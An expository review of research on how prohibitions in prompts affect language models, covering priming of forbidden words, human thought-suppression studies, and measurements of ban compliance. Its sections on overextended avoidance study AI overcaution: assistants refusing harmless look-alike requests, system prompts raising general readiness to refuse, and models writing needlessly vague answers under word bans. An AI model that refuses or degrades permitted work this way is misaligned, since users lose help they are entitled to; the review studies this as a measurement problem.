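# Priming and overextended avoidance when language models are shown forbidden examples

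## The two failures and how to tell them from ordinary disobedience

Many instructions given to large language models are prohibitions, such as "do not mention a competitor," "do not give legal advice," or "do not write like the sample below." A prohibition can fail in two opposite ways. The model may produce the forbidden thing more often because the prohibition mentioned it, or it may avoid harmless things that resemble the forbidden one.

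A user asks a model for the capital of France and adds that the answer must not contain the word "Paris". The model replies "Paris", though it could have said "the city on the Seine" or admitted that it couldn't answer under that rule. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) uses this case to introduce experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In an invented example of the second failure, a toy shop's website assistant is told not to discuss weapons, and it declines to answer when a parent asks which water pistol holds the most water.

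Both cases are failures, but neither shows that the prohibition caused the failure. The model may have ignored the ban on "Paris" and given the answer it would have given anyway. The shop's assistant may balk at the word "pistol" regardless of its instructions. We can attribute a failure to the prohibition only if we know what the model does without it, and published experiments do not always measure that.

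### What a prohibition puts in front of the model

A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) according to probabilities that depend on all the text so far, including the instructions. The meaning of "do not use the word Paris" lowers the probability of "Paris", but the word's presence in the instruction can also raise it. Priming is a rise in the probability of an output because the prompt or the training text contained it.

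A prompt affects a model only while it is present, whereas training changes the model's internal numbers and so affects every later conversation. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of ways to give models feedback in words, separates methods that leave the model unchanged from methods that persistently reshape it. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLVF* that a rule in a prompt has to accompany every future query, and that as rules accumulate it becomes hard to tell which apply. Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, removes the need to repeat the rule, but any mistake in the training also persists. An experiment with a ban in a prompt is therefore weak evidence about what happens when developers train on the same sentence.

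Prohibitions can also be given as instructions or as examples. A negative instruction states what not to produce. It may name the forbidden target, as in "do not mention Paris", or rule it out without naming it, as in "do not mention any city". A negative example is a sample of unwanted output marked as wrong, such as a rejected product description labeled "do not write like this". Most of the sample's vocabulary, length and layout may have been acceptable, so the model often has to infer which feature caused the rejection.

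That is easier when the example is a near miss, a negative example that differs from a permitted case in one respect. The idea goes back to computer scientist Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning. In *Lecture 15* of a 2010 MIT course, Winston used toy blocks to show how a program refines its description of an arch by comparing examples with near misses. Two upright blocks with a gap between them and a third block across the top make an arch. If the gap is closed, the same three blocks no longer make an arch, so the gap must matter. A picture of a teapot is also a negative example, but it teaches almost nothing about arches.

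Something similar holds for language models, at least in training. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) fine-tuned small open models on wrong answers to school science questions. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", the right answer is table salt. "Salt water" is a plausible mistake, while "is playing the piano" is an irrelevant answer taken from an unrelated test. Training on plausible mistakes raised accuracy most, but training on irrelevant answers also helped.

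Hamdan and Yuret got this result by training one version of the model to give wrong answers a *high* probability, then subtracting its scores from those of a version trained on right answers. The subtraction steered the output away from wrong answers. When a model reads a rejected sample in its prompt, only the label marks the sample as something to avoid, so the benefit they found does not automatically carry over to prompts.

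### Three prompts to compare

Suppose a model produces a word in 40% of its answers despite an instruction not to. Whether the ban helped depends on the baseline probability, which is how likely the model is to produce the word without the ban (Rana calls this "semantic pressure"). If the baseline is 90%, the ban helped a great deal, but if it is 5%, the ban made the word more likely.

A full comparison needs three prompts that differ only in how they treat the target. The prompt does not name the target in the absent condition, names it neutrally or asks for it in the mentioned condition, and names and forbids it in the prohibited condition. The figures below are invented, and the rate under the ban is the same in every row.

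| Invented case | Absent | Mentioned neutrally | Prohibited | What the ban did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question almost demands the word | 90% | 95% | 40% | Helped, though the model often disobeyed |
| The word is unlikely until someone names it | 5% | 60% | 40% | Did worse than silence, better than a bare mention |
| Forbidding the word adds to the effect of naming it | 5% | 25% | 40% | Did worse than silence and worse than a bare mention |

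The table separates three claims that people confuse. The weakest is that bans sometimes fail, which any row supports. The second, backfire, is that the model produces more of the target in the prohibited condition than in the absent condition. This is true when the model rarely uses the word until someone names it, but in that case naming the word causes the increase and the "do not" partly reverses it, so a writer who wants less of the target should avoid naming it. The strongest claim is that forbidding the target produces more of it than mentioning it neutrally. This is the closest of the three to ironic process theory, a psychological account which holds that trying to suppress a thought can make it more accessible.

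We can sort published results the same way. On questions where Rana's model would have given the forbidden word at least 80% of the time, 44% of its answers under the ban still contained it. That is a lot of disobedience, but also a large improvement over the model's behavior without the ban. Rana also found individual questions on which the ban raised the word's probability. But the experiment had no condition that mentioned the word without forbidding it, so we can't tell whether the prohibition caused the increase or whether any sentence containing the word would have.

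*Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) compared chatbots with and without an instruction to avoid a topic. With the instruction, the rate of mentions rose from 33% to 36% in OpenHermes-7B, a small model of the time, while the same kind of instruction cut it from 33% to 13% in GPT-4. Neither model is current, but the results show that a ban can help one model and fail to help another. The instruction did not name the topic, but the user asked about it directly in some test conversations, so it was not always absent. The ban also came with a suggestion of what to discuss instead, which may account for some of GPT-4's improvement.

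Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) come closest to the full design in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment", either alone or with a request to include a white bear, an instruction not to mention one, or a ban on something irrelevant, such as flowers. The irrelevant ban is a useful control because a ban of any kind might change how a model writes. The target appeared in 10.0% of outputs when the prompt left it out, 48.3% when the prompt requested it, 12.3% under the irrelevant ban, and none when the prompt forbade it. The zero calls for some caution because their method drops outputs containing the forbidden word from analyses of the prohibited condition. Still, these figures show no sign of backfire.

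Ramnauth and Scassellati also tested a version of the strongest claim on the model's internal activity. They found the concept easier to detect there after a ban than when the prompt didn't mention it, but not consistently easier than after a request for it. A request is a demanding comparison because it both names the word and pushes the model towards it. A sentence that merely happened to contain "white bear" would have been a fairer test.

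The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reported "rebound" in open models of up to about 20 billion parameters. The researchers told each model not to mention a word, inserted distracting text of varying length, and then measured the word's probability. Their rebound curves compare each measurement with the average after the longest distractors, on the assumption that the ban has worn off by then and the model has returned to its natural tendency. But the prompts with the longest distractors still contain both the word and the ban, so a positive value means that the word was more likely soon after the ban than long after it. This could also happen with a word that the prompt had praised, or even if the ban had lowered the word's probability at every distance. Mann and colleagues also ran a matched condition without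 the ban, which is the relevant comparison for backfire, but the curves do not use it.

The measurements are in bits, where each bit is a doubling of probability. A rise from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand is more than three bits, but hardly any reader of the model's output would notice it.

### The matching test for harmless look-alikes

Overextended avoidance means avoiding permitted things because they resemble the forbidden target. Declining a harmless request for this reason is usually called over-refusal. A look-alike and a near miss lie close together on opposite sides of the line between permitted and forbidden. The water pistol, for example, differs from a forbidden case in one respect, which makes it permitted.

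The test for overextended avoidance again compares the model with and without the prohibition, counting how often it refuses harmless look-alikes. It also needs harmless requests unrelated to the target, such as questions about delivery times. Suppose, with invented numbers once more, that the toy shop's assistant declines 4% of questions about water pistols and foam swords before the shop adds its rule, and 30% afterwards. If refusals of delivery questions stay at 1%, the assistant is applying the rule to things that resemble weapons. If they rise to 28% as well, the rule has made the assistant reluctant in general, and resemblance explains little of the change. If the assistant was already declining 30% of the water pistol questions before the rule, the cause lies in its training or in some other instruction.

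Stephan and colleagues used this kind of grouping in their work on rules that models apply too broadly. One of their rules is to answer specific Python coding questions with only code. A request to write a queue in Python falls within the rule. "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" only resembles such a request, and a question about the date of the Haitian revolution is unrelated. A model that answers the Julia question with a code snippet has overextended the rule, even though it hasn't refused anything.

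A look-alike is not always clearly permitted. A shop that forbids talk of weapons might also want its model to avoid discussing toy guns, in which case refusing to discuss them is obedience. The test's designer has to decide beforehand what is permitted, and this takes some work for refusal benchmarks. *OR-Bench* (2024), for instance, prompts a model to rewrite harmful requests so that they still sound alarming but have harmless answers.

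Requests that the model *should* refuse belong in the test too, because a prohibition that costs some harmless answers may be buying something with them. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measure this with signal detection theory, a standard method for separating how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of safe ones it refuses. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. Then

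*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

measures how well refusals separate unsafe from safe requests, and

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

measures reluctance to refuse, with lower values meaning readier refusal. Suppose a mildly worded rule leads the shop's assistant to refuse 90% of real weapons questions and 10% of look-alikes, and a sterner one leads it to refuse 97% and 25%. The sterner rule seems to have made the assistant more vigilant. But *d′* is 2.56 under both, while *c* has dropped from 0 to −0.60. The assistant is no better at telling a pistol from a water pistol. It just refuses more.

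Gupta and Tanwisuth found much the same pattern in real models. They gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the same requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. Every model refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusing than under prompts that stressed answering, whereas changes in *d′* were smaller and less consistent. The three proprietary models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence on them is thin. All the safe requests came from a benchmark of harmless questions that look sensitive, and the main statistical tests compared system prompts with each other, excluding runs without one. The results are good evidence that instructions can change a model's general readiness to refuse, but they don't show whether a rule spreads to look-alikes or makes the model refuse more of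 everything, because telling these apart also requires the delivery questions.

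## Experiments on people: suppressed thoughts, prohibitions and flawed examples

Psychologists studied failed prohibitions decades before anyone gave one to a language model, and papers on models still use their white bear example and the term "rebound". The example comes from a story that Dostoyevsky supposedly challenged his brother not to think of a white bear, which left the boy perplexed for a long while. Research on people offers several explanations of why a ban might backfire, including some that don't require a human mind.

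### The white bear experiments

In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression*, Wegner, Schneider and colleagues (1987) asked 34 undergraduates to sit alone with a tape recorder and say aloud whatever came to mind. After a practice run, half spent five minutes trying not to think of a white bear, ringing a bell whenever they failed, and then five minutes trying to think of one. The other half did the tasks in the opposite order. The researchers counted bell rings and spoken mentions, treating a ring and a mention together as one thought.

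Students who began by trying not to think of a white bear couldn't fully suppress the thought, and had it about 6.3 times in five minutes. But suppression worked fairly well compared with a request to think of a white bear, since students who began with that request had the thought 16.4 times. The experiment had no condition in which the bear went unmentioned and none in which it was mentioned neutrally, so it can't show whether the ban itself caused the intrusions.

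When the experimenter then asked the suppressors to think of a white bear, they reported 22.1 thoughts, against 16.4 for the students who had started with that task. Their bell rings also became more frequent from minute to minute, whereas they became less frequent in every other period. Wegner and colleagues called this surge a rebound. The comparison isn't perfect, because the higher figure comes from the second half of the session and the lower one from the first. Fatigue should have reduced the higher figure, but practice might have increased it.

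Wegner and colleagues proposed that the rebound comes from a process they called negative cuing. People who are trying not to think of a white bear have nothing in particular to think about instead, so their attention wanders from the light switch to the furniture to the experimenter. Each of these becomes weakly linked with the bear as something that is *not* a white bear, and so becomes a reminder of it.

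If this is right, a single fixed distraction should leave fewer reminders. In a second experiment, the researchers told one group to think of a red Volkswagen whenever the bear came to mind. When these students were later free to think of the bear, they had 21.0 white bear thoughts, compared with 34.1 among ordinary suppressors and 15.5 among students who started by thinking of the bear. Thinking of the Volkswagen did not reliably reduce intrusions during suppression.

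The ordinary suppressors in this second experiment had also reported more intrusions while suppressing than the comparison group did in its own suppression period, 9.2 against 4.1. Wegner and colleagues raised the possibility that these students may have been readier to ring the bell. The groups did not show this difference in the time they spent talking about the bear during suppression. Talking time afterwards still suggested a rebound, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

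The students in Wegner's experiment had to avoid thinking of a white bear, whereas a language model told not to mention Paris only has to keep the word out of its answer. Someone who thought of a white bear without mentioning it would fail Wegner's task but would satisfy a ban like the model's.

### Ironic process theory

In *Ironic processes of mental control*, Wegner (1994) replaced the account of wandering attention with a broader theory in which two mental processes work together as follows:

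1. A person who wants to avoid a thought searches for other things to think about. This search is conscious and takes effort.
2. A second process looks for signs of the unwanted thought, so that the person can return to the search if it appears. This monitoring is unconscious and takes little effort.
3. Monitoring for the thought makes it slightly easier to bring to mind.
4. Normally the effortful search fills the mind with other things and hides this cost. Stress, time pressure or a second task weakens the search but leaves the monitor running, and the unwanted thought breaks through.

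Psychologists call the burden in the last step mental or cognitive load. The theory predicts that a person trying to avoid a thought will mostly succeed when nothing else demands attention. Under enough load, the attempt should not only fail more often but also produce more of the thought.

A later review, *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* (Wegner, 2009), collected experiments that fit the prediction. People doing a word association task under time pressure blurted out a word more often when they were trying to suppress it than when they were trying to concentrate on it. *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993) reported a similar effect with mood. People recalled a happy or sad event while trying to change how they felt. They succeeded if they had nothing else to do, but those who were also rehearsing a nine-digit number reported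 a change opposite to the one they wanted.

Experiments on physical movement give a cleaner comparison between forbidding something and not mentioning it. In a 1998 experiment, Wegner, Ansfield and Pilloff asked people to hold a pendulum steady and told some of them specifically not to let it swing in one direction. When participants also had to do a mental task, the pendulum swung in that direction more often if they had been told to prevent it.

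An experiment by Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006) is closer to what a chatbot does, because it tested what people said and not just what they thought. A speaker described a triangle to a listener who couldn't see a second, larger triangle nearby. Speakers told to keep the hidden shape secret were *more* likely to say "small triangle", which revealed that there was a larger one.

In his 2009 review, Wegner noted that ironic effects are often small, that experimenters often have to add artificial load to produce them, and that successful control is probably far more common than ironic error.

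### What the meta-analyses found

Later researchers averaged the results of these experiments in meta-analyses. In a review also titled *Paradoxical effects of thought suppression*, Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found a small to moderate rebound. It was no larger among people with clinical diagnoses, although few studies included them. But while people were suppressing the unwanted thoughts, they had fewer of them than people who were concentrating on them. Magee, Harden and Teachman found the same in a 2012 meta-analysis.

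Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, objected that neither review had tested the theory under the conditions the theory specifies. They collected 31 studies and separated those that imposed a load from those that didn't. The effects below are differences, in standard deviations, between people told to suppress a thought and people told to concentrate on it. A positive number means that the suppressors thought about it more, or could call it to mind more easily.

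| When researchers measured the thought | Load during suppression | Comparisons | Average effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression | No | 35 | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) |
| During suppression | Yes | 7 | +0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) |
| Afterwards | No | 38 | +0.19 (0.02 to 0.36) |
| Afterwards | Yes | 3 | +0.08 (−0.75 to 0.90) |

The large negative effect is unsurprising, since the comparison group was trying to have the thought. The positive effect under load is striking for the same reason. But load interferes with concentration as well as suppression, so part of the gap may come from people in the comparison group who failed to keep the thought in mind. The table doesn't show how suppressors compare with people who had no instruction, because Wang and colleagues left out comparisons with people who could think about anything they liked.

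The results under load also varied with how researchers measured thoughts. Five of the seven comparisons showed an ironic effect, and all five used measures other than self-report, such as how much a word slowed people down when they had to name its color. The two that used self-report pointed the opposite way. Wang and colleagues suspect that self-reports miss automatic intrusions or that participants underreport their failures.

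Another possibility is that the type of measure matters more than the load. Only one experiment in the collection used neither self-report nor a load during suppression, and it also found an ironic effect (+0.99), though with just 29 people. The best evidence that load matters comes from experiments that varied it. Wegner and Erber did this in 1992 and found that suppressors did better than concentrators when there was no load, but worse when there was.

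The evidence for the rebound is weaker. Small studies are more likely to be published if their results are dramatic, and when Wang and colleagues corrected for this, the average rebound fell to −0.07, statistically indistinguishable from zero. They warn that the correction is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. By their calculation, the first white bear experiment, with 34 people, gives a rebound of +0.57, but the four largest samples, with 87 to 144 people each, all give slightly negative figures, between −0.12 and −0.19. Three of those four compared the same people before and after suppression, so tiredness might have hidden a small rebound.

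Purdon (2020), in *Thought Suppression*, also objects that people treat the ironic increase as established fact, although the results are highly inconsistent and depend heavily on experimental artifacts. A recent review, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts*, concludes that the white bear rebound is often absent and that publication bias has probably inflated it. The review finds more reliable results from the think/no-think task, in which people practice stopping a memory when they see a reminder of it. They later tend to remember the suppressed material less well.

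Even thoughts about strong fears don't seem to rebound after people suppress them. *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* describes a study in which people practiced blocking thoughts about their own fears. The researchers found no rebound three months later, although suppressed fears no longer showed an advantage over untrained ones.

People who can give their full attention to avoiding a thought mostly succeed, at least for a few minutes. The white bear experiments are therefore weak evidence that bans generally backfire.

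### Reactance and the appeal of the forbidden

A ban might also backfire because people resent it. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance, a threat to people's freedom to choose motivates them to restore it, which makes the forbidden option more attractive.

Wegner and colleagues considered reactance as an explanation for the rebound and found it inadequate. An order to think of a white bear restricts freedom as much as an order not to, so reactance should have made students who first had to think of the bear especially keen to avoid it when the instructions changed. Instead, they had 7.3 white bear thoughts while suppressing, compared with 6.3 for students who suppressed first. Reactance may still inflate laboratory results, as Wang and colleagues point out, because the experimenter imposes the ban, whereas in everyday life people usually decide for themselves what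 to put out of mind.

The two theories make different predictions about bans that people impose on themselves. In Wegner's theory, such a ban can backfire as easily as an order, and what matters is whether the person is distracted. Reactance occurs only if the ban feels like an intrusion, and distraction plays no special role in it. Reactance also concerns what people *want*, whereas Wegner's monitor can bring to mind something nobody wants. In one of Wegner's examples, a guest crosses a room thinking "don't spill" and then tips red wine onto the carpet, with no hidden desire to ruin it.

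Some findings could support either theory. In one experiment that Wegner describes, researchers paired people at random to play footsie under a table. Participants felt more attracted to their partner if they had to keep the contact secret from the others. Wegner attributes this to suppression, but being told to keep a secret is also a restriction.

### Words that stay active after "not"

The simplest explanation for backfire is that "not" doesn't fully cancel the word after it. Psychologists test this with priming experiments, which measure whether reading one word makes a related word easier to process. Maciuszek (2013), in *Don't pay attention to what you see!*, describes a study by Giora and colleagues in which both "sharp" and "not sharp" primed the word "piercing". On this account, a prohibition leaves some of the activation that any mention would have caused. This explanation doesn't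 require a monitor, distraction or resentment. It also gives us no reason to expect a ban to have a stronger effect than a neutral mention, since the mention causes all of the effect.

Maciuszek's own experiments can test that point because they compare leaving something unmentioned, mentioning it, prohibiting it and directly ordering it. In the first experiment, 80 students read part of a Lucky Luke comic and then took an unexpected quiz. Each group's introduction to the comic either left out its gangster, mentioned him as a character, told readers to pay special attention to him, or told them not to pay attention to him.

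Students who had read the ban answered more questions about the gangster correctly than students who had read the neutral mention or nothing about him. They did no worse on questions about the rest of the comic, so the ban hadn't made them ignore other things. The ban therefore seems to have added to the effect of naming him, but each group had only 20 people, and telling readers to ignore a gangster may suggest that he is interesting.

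Two further experiments did not clearly repeat the result. Students saw first names from several countries on a screen and pressed a key for the color of each name. The instructions did not mention the Jewish names on the list, mentioned them, told students to pay attention to them, or told students not to. Afterwards the students wrote down every name they could remember. The percentages show how often they recalled the Jewish names.

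| Instruction | With four colors | With two colors |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of Jewish names | 21.7% | 25.0% |
| Neutral mention | 38.9% | 47.4% |
| "Do not pay attention" | 45.5% | 63.6% |
| "Pay attention" | 58.3% | 86.4% |

Recall was higher after the ban than after a neutral mention in both experiments, but neither difference was statistically significant. With two colors, the ban clearly increased recall compared with no mention. With four colors, that increase is doubtful, because Maciuszek marks it as significant but the reported chi-square of 2.84 corresponds to a *p* value of about 0.09. These results fit the idea that naming something accounts for much of the increase in recall, but they leave open whether "do not" adds anything.

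Students who had to pay attention to the names took longer to identify the colors, but students who had to ignore them did not. Maciuszek infers that the ban drew students' attention to the names automatically and that they weren't deliberately studying them. Remembering the instruction may also have helped, because a warning about Jewish names is a useful hint when trying to reconstruct the list.

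### Copying flaws from a sample design

None of these experiments showed people a bad piece of work and asked them to do better. The nearest evidence comes from research on design fixation, the tendency of designers to reuse features of an example they have seen. In *Design Fixation* (1991), which introduced the term, Jansson and Smith gave engineers and engineering students design problems and showed half of them a flawed sample solution. Those who saw the sample reproduced its features more often, including the flawed ones.

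In one of the problems, participants designed a spill-proof coffee cup. The instructions ruled out straws, but the sample design had one, and people who saw it were more likely to put straws in their own designs. They often followed the sample despite the written prohibition. However, nobody had marked the sample as bad, so a participant could reasonably have taken it as a hint about what the experimenters would accept.

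Smith, Ward and Schumacher removed some of that ambiguity in *Constraining Effects of Examples in a Creative Generation Task* (1993). They asked people to invent toys or creatures from another planet after looking at examples that shared several features. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail. People who saw them drew creatures with those features more often than people who didn't. In one experiment, telling participants to make their ideas as different from the examples as possible did not reduce the copying.

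A more specific instruction did help in *Following the Wrong Footsteps* by Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005). Participants who were not trained designers worked on design problems. One group saw no example, a second saw a flawed example with a description of it, and a third saw the flawed example with an instruction to avoid its problematic features. The second group copied flaws from the example, and the third group did so less.

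These results may differ because some instructions left people more to work out than others. Someone told to be different from three alien creatures has to notice that four legs is a feature and not just what animals look like, while someone told which parts of a coffee cup are faulty doesn't have to work this out. The experiments also used different tasks and materials, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

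Design fixation can occur without any attempt to suppress a thought. People may build on the ready-made answer in an example without realizing how much of it they have kept. Under Wegner's theory, the effort to avoid the flaw would cause the problem, but the coffee cup experiments suggest that people copy more when nobody tells them to avoid that particular flaw.

### Which predictions could apply to a language model

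The effect of negated words carries over most easily to language models, because it requires only that a word keep influencing the text that follows even when it is negated. If this is the only effect in language models, banning a word may make it more likely to appear than not mentioning it would, but should not make it more likely to appear than a neutral mention would.

Copying from examples could carry over to language models for much the same reason. If models resemble the people in the design experiments, an instruction that identifies the fault should work better than "do not write like this".

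Wegner's prediction about load is harder to transfer to language models. It depends on an effortful search and a monitor that takes little effort, both drawing on a limited supply of attention, and nothing in the basic design of a language model corresponds to these two processes. A long stretch of distracting text might weaken a ban, but Wegner predicts that under load a ban makes the word more likely than it would be with no ban at all. Mann and colleagues treat the length of the distracting text as load, yet reading more text is not obviously like rehearsing a nine-digit number. A model that writes out its reasoning can check a draft for a forbidden word, and may repeat the word in the process. This check is a kind of explicit monitor, but there is no clear reason why distraction would stop everything else and leave it running.

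Negative cuing doesn't apply neatly to language models either. People form new associations while they suppress a thought, and these could outlast the task. An ordinary conversation doesn't change a model's weights, so if a word became more common after a user lifted a ban, the simpler explanation would be that the word was still in the conversation. Giving a model something else to write about, as the red Volkswagen gave people something else to think about, might still help because it makes another answer more likely.

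Reactance requires someone who values being free to choose. A model trained on human writing could imitate a defiant person without valuing that freedom. If it does, the tone of a ban should matter as well as the words it contains. An overbearing "you are never allowed to say Paris" should produce more mentions of Paris than a polite request to leave the word out.

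## Prompt experiments that forbid a named word

The simplest test of a prohibition is to forbid a word and count how often the model still uses it. The result depends heavily on how likely the model was to use the word without the prohibition, and on how much freedom it has to say something else.

### Early tests of negation

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 models of several sizes ordinary prompts and negated versions that asked for the opposite. Larger models tended to do worse on the negated prompts, and the average score over both kinds stayed at about 50%. A model that ignored the word "not" would produce the same pattern, because any gain on the ordinary prompts would be offset by a loss on the negated ones.

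That trend did not always continue as models grew. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports results on eleven tasks from a contest for problems on which larger models do worse. On six of them, performance fell with size and then recovered in the largest models. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks showed a steady decline.

Keeping something out of a reply is a different task from understanding a negation. Castricato and colleagues came closer to testing this kind of avoidance in 2024, when they told chatbots to avoid a topic. With the instruction, OpenHermes-7B did slightly worse and GPT-4 did much better. OpenHermes-13B mentioned the topic 34% of the time with or without the instruction, while Llama-2-13B-Chat's rate fell from 33% to 25%.

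They then trained the two OpenHermes models on pairs of replies, one that raised a forbidden topic and one that avoided it. After this training, the smaller model mentioned the topic 17% of the time when told not to, and the larger one 15%, close to GPT-4's 13%. Without the instruction, both mentioned it 34% of the time. Models of this size could therefore learn to obey such a ban, though their original training hadn't taught them to.

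### How baseline probability changes the effect of a ban

Rana studied the baseline in much more detail, using 2,500 prompts that each call for one word. They include idioms ("Spill the ___"), facts, and surreal sentences with a gap. Rana kept a prompt only if a second model, which couldn't see the intended word, gave that word as its best answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered each prompt 16 times with an instruction not to use the word, for a total of 40,000 answers.

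Rana measured the baseline, *P*₀, by adding up the probabilities that an answer would begin with the word in any capitalization. This sum excludes longer words, so "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". The middle rows below include fewer prompts because the model rarely gave the word an intermediate probability.

| Baseline probability of the word | Prompts | Answers that contained it despite the ban |
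|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

Rana summarized the trend with a logistic curve,

*p* = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 · *P*₀),

where *p* is the chance that an answer breaks the ban and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the baseline is 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67 and *p* is about 6%. If the baseline is 0.9, the sum is −0.47 and *p* is about 39%. By this estimate, the ban takes a word from 10% to 6%, or from 90% to 39%.

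The curve describes averages, and individual prompts vary widely around it. It is also inaccurate at the far left, where it predicts that 5% of answers will contain a word the model would never have used. This prediction arises because a curve of this shape can't reach zero, so it isn't evidence of backfire.

The changes in probability are better evidence. Rana divided the prompts by whether the model's most likely answer under the ban contained the forbidden word, and reported the average drop in the word's probability for each group. In the top band, the drop was 0.90 on the 465 prompts where the ban worked and 0.19 on the 438 where it failed. In the lowest band, it was 0.02 on 942 prompts where the ban worked and −0.41 on 62 where it failed, which means that the word became *more* likely on those 62. Weighting the groups by size gives the average for each band:

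- Top band: (465 × 0.90 + 438 × 0.19) / 903 ≈ 0.56
- Lowest band: (942 × 0.02 − 62 × 0.41) / 1,004 ≈ −0.01

The ban lowers a word's probability most when the model was almost certain to say the word, but these are also the cases where it fails most often. It removes more than half of the word's probability, yet the word still appears in 44% of answers. Part of the difference between likely and unlikely words is arithmetic, since a word that starts at 5% can't lose 56 percentage points. It could still have lost five, but words in the lowest band lost nothing on average.

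The ban clearly backfired on 62 prompts, which that average doesn't show. We should expect any group chosen this way to show a rise, because a word that starts below 20% usually has to become more likely before it can be the model's top answer. The rises are still real and large. The ban raised the word's probability by some amount on about 16% of all 2,500 prompts.

The way Rana selected the prompts suggests that a ban may backfire by giving the model an answer it had missed. Every forbidden word is a good answer, since a second model chose it without help, and when Qwen gave the word a low probability, it had often missed that answer. For example, one of the surreal prompts needs the word "where" to make grammatical sense, and the instruction not to use "where" would reveal this solution to a model that hadn't found it. If this explanation is right, a ban on a word unrelated to the question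 should be less likely to backfire. Rana's prompts can't test that, because none of them forbids an irrelevant word.

The one-word format also makes some bans very hard to obey. If the prompt forbids "beans", the model can still complete "Spill the ___" with "tea". But if the question is the capital of France and the prompt forbids "Paris", the model has to give a wrong answer, break the one-word rule or use the forbidden word. A failure rate of 44% under these conditions is weak evidence of how often the model would fail in an essay, where it could rephrase the sentence.

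Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires in Games*, found a similar dependence on the baseline in eight very small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) playing Sokoban, Connect Four and Othello. When a move failed, the program running the game wrote the move and an error message into the transcript and asked for another move. This feedback identifies a move that doesn't work, though it doesn't explicitly forbid it.

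Moves with a probability below 1% were never the model's top choice before the failed attempt, but they were its top choice in 22% of cases afterwards. Moves with a probability above 30% fell from being the top choice in 91% of cases before the attempt to 38% after it.

Gumaan also included a neutral mention, which Rana's experiment lacks, in which the program wrote down the move and replied only "Move received". Gumaan then measured how closely a move's log-probability after the message followed its log-probability before. A slope of 1 would mean that the model's preferences among moves were unchanged, and a slope of 0 that they had disappeared. The slope was 0.18 after an error message and 0.24 after the neutral one, so most of the change seems to come from writing the move down rather than from saying it failed.

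Gumaan points out that almost any change to a prompt will blur a model's earlier preferences. But when the program described the failure without repeating the move, the slope was 0.75, so repeating the move clearly matters. These are tiny models given game transcripts, and the result may not carry over to instructions given to larger ones. It does show that an unlikely word or move can become more likely without any special effect of "do not".

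### Bans that leave room to rephrase

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using the most obvious related words, which are listed on the card. Players would probably use these words if they were allowed, but they can usually describe the target without them. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave 194 Italian Taboo cards to two open models, Google's Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models wrote descriptions of up to 30 words, first without seeing the forbidden list and then with an instruction to avoid the listed words and any others with the same root.

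| Model | Followed the rules, no list | Followed the rules, list in prompt | Used a listed word, no list | Used a listed word, list in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 52.1% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 55.2% | 16.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 45.9% | 1.0% |

The ban worked far better here than in the top band of Rana's experiment, even though Gemma-3-4B is smaller than the model Rana tested. A likely reason is that Gemma was free to rephrase, though the studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison.

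Writing out its reasoning first also seems to have helped gpt-oss-20b, but some of the gain may come from a penalty on repeated words. Candussio and colleagues added this penalty only when the model was reasoning, to stop it from looping. Such penalties often apply to words in the prompt as well, which would include the forbidden list.

In the study, instructing the model to avoid the forbidden words may also have made its descriptions less helpful. People guessed the target word 23% of the time from descriptions written under the instruction, compared with 38% when software instead blocked the forbidden words as the model wrote. Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructed models become overly cautious and write vague descriptions. That would be overextended avoidance, since the rules permit plenty of informative words.

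But models also used the target word itself more often when software blocked the listed words. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b did so in 17.5% of its descriptions, compared with 3.1% when it had only the instruction. The target word is easy to guess when the description contains it, so caution may explain only part of the gap.

The Taboo cards forbid words that a model would probably use. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested 17 concepts that a model was much less likely to mention without a ban. Llama-3.1-8B wrote freely about 136 settings connected with these concepts, and explicit mentions fell from 10.0% without the ban to none with it.

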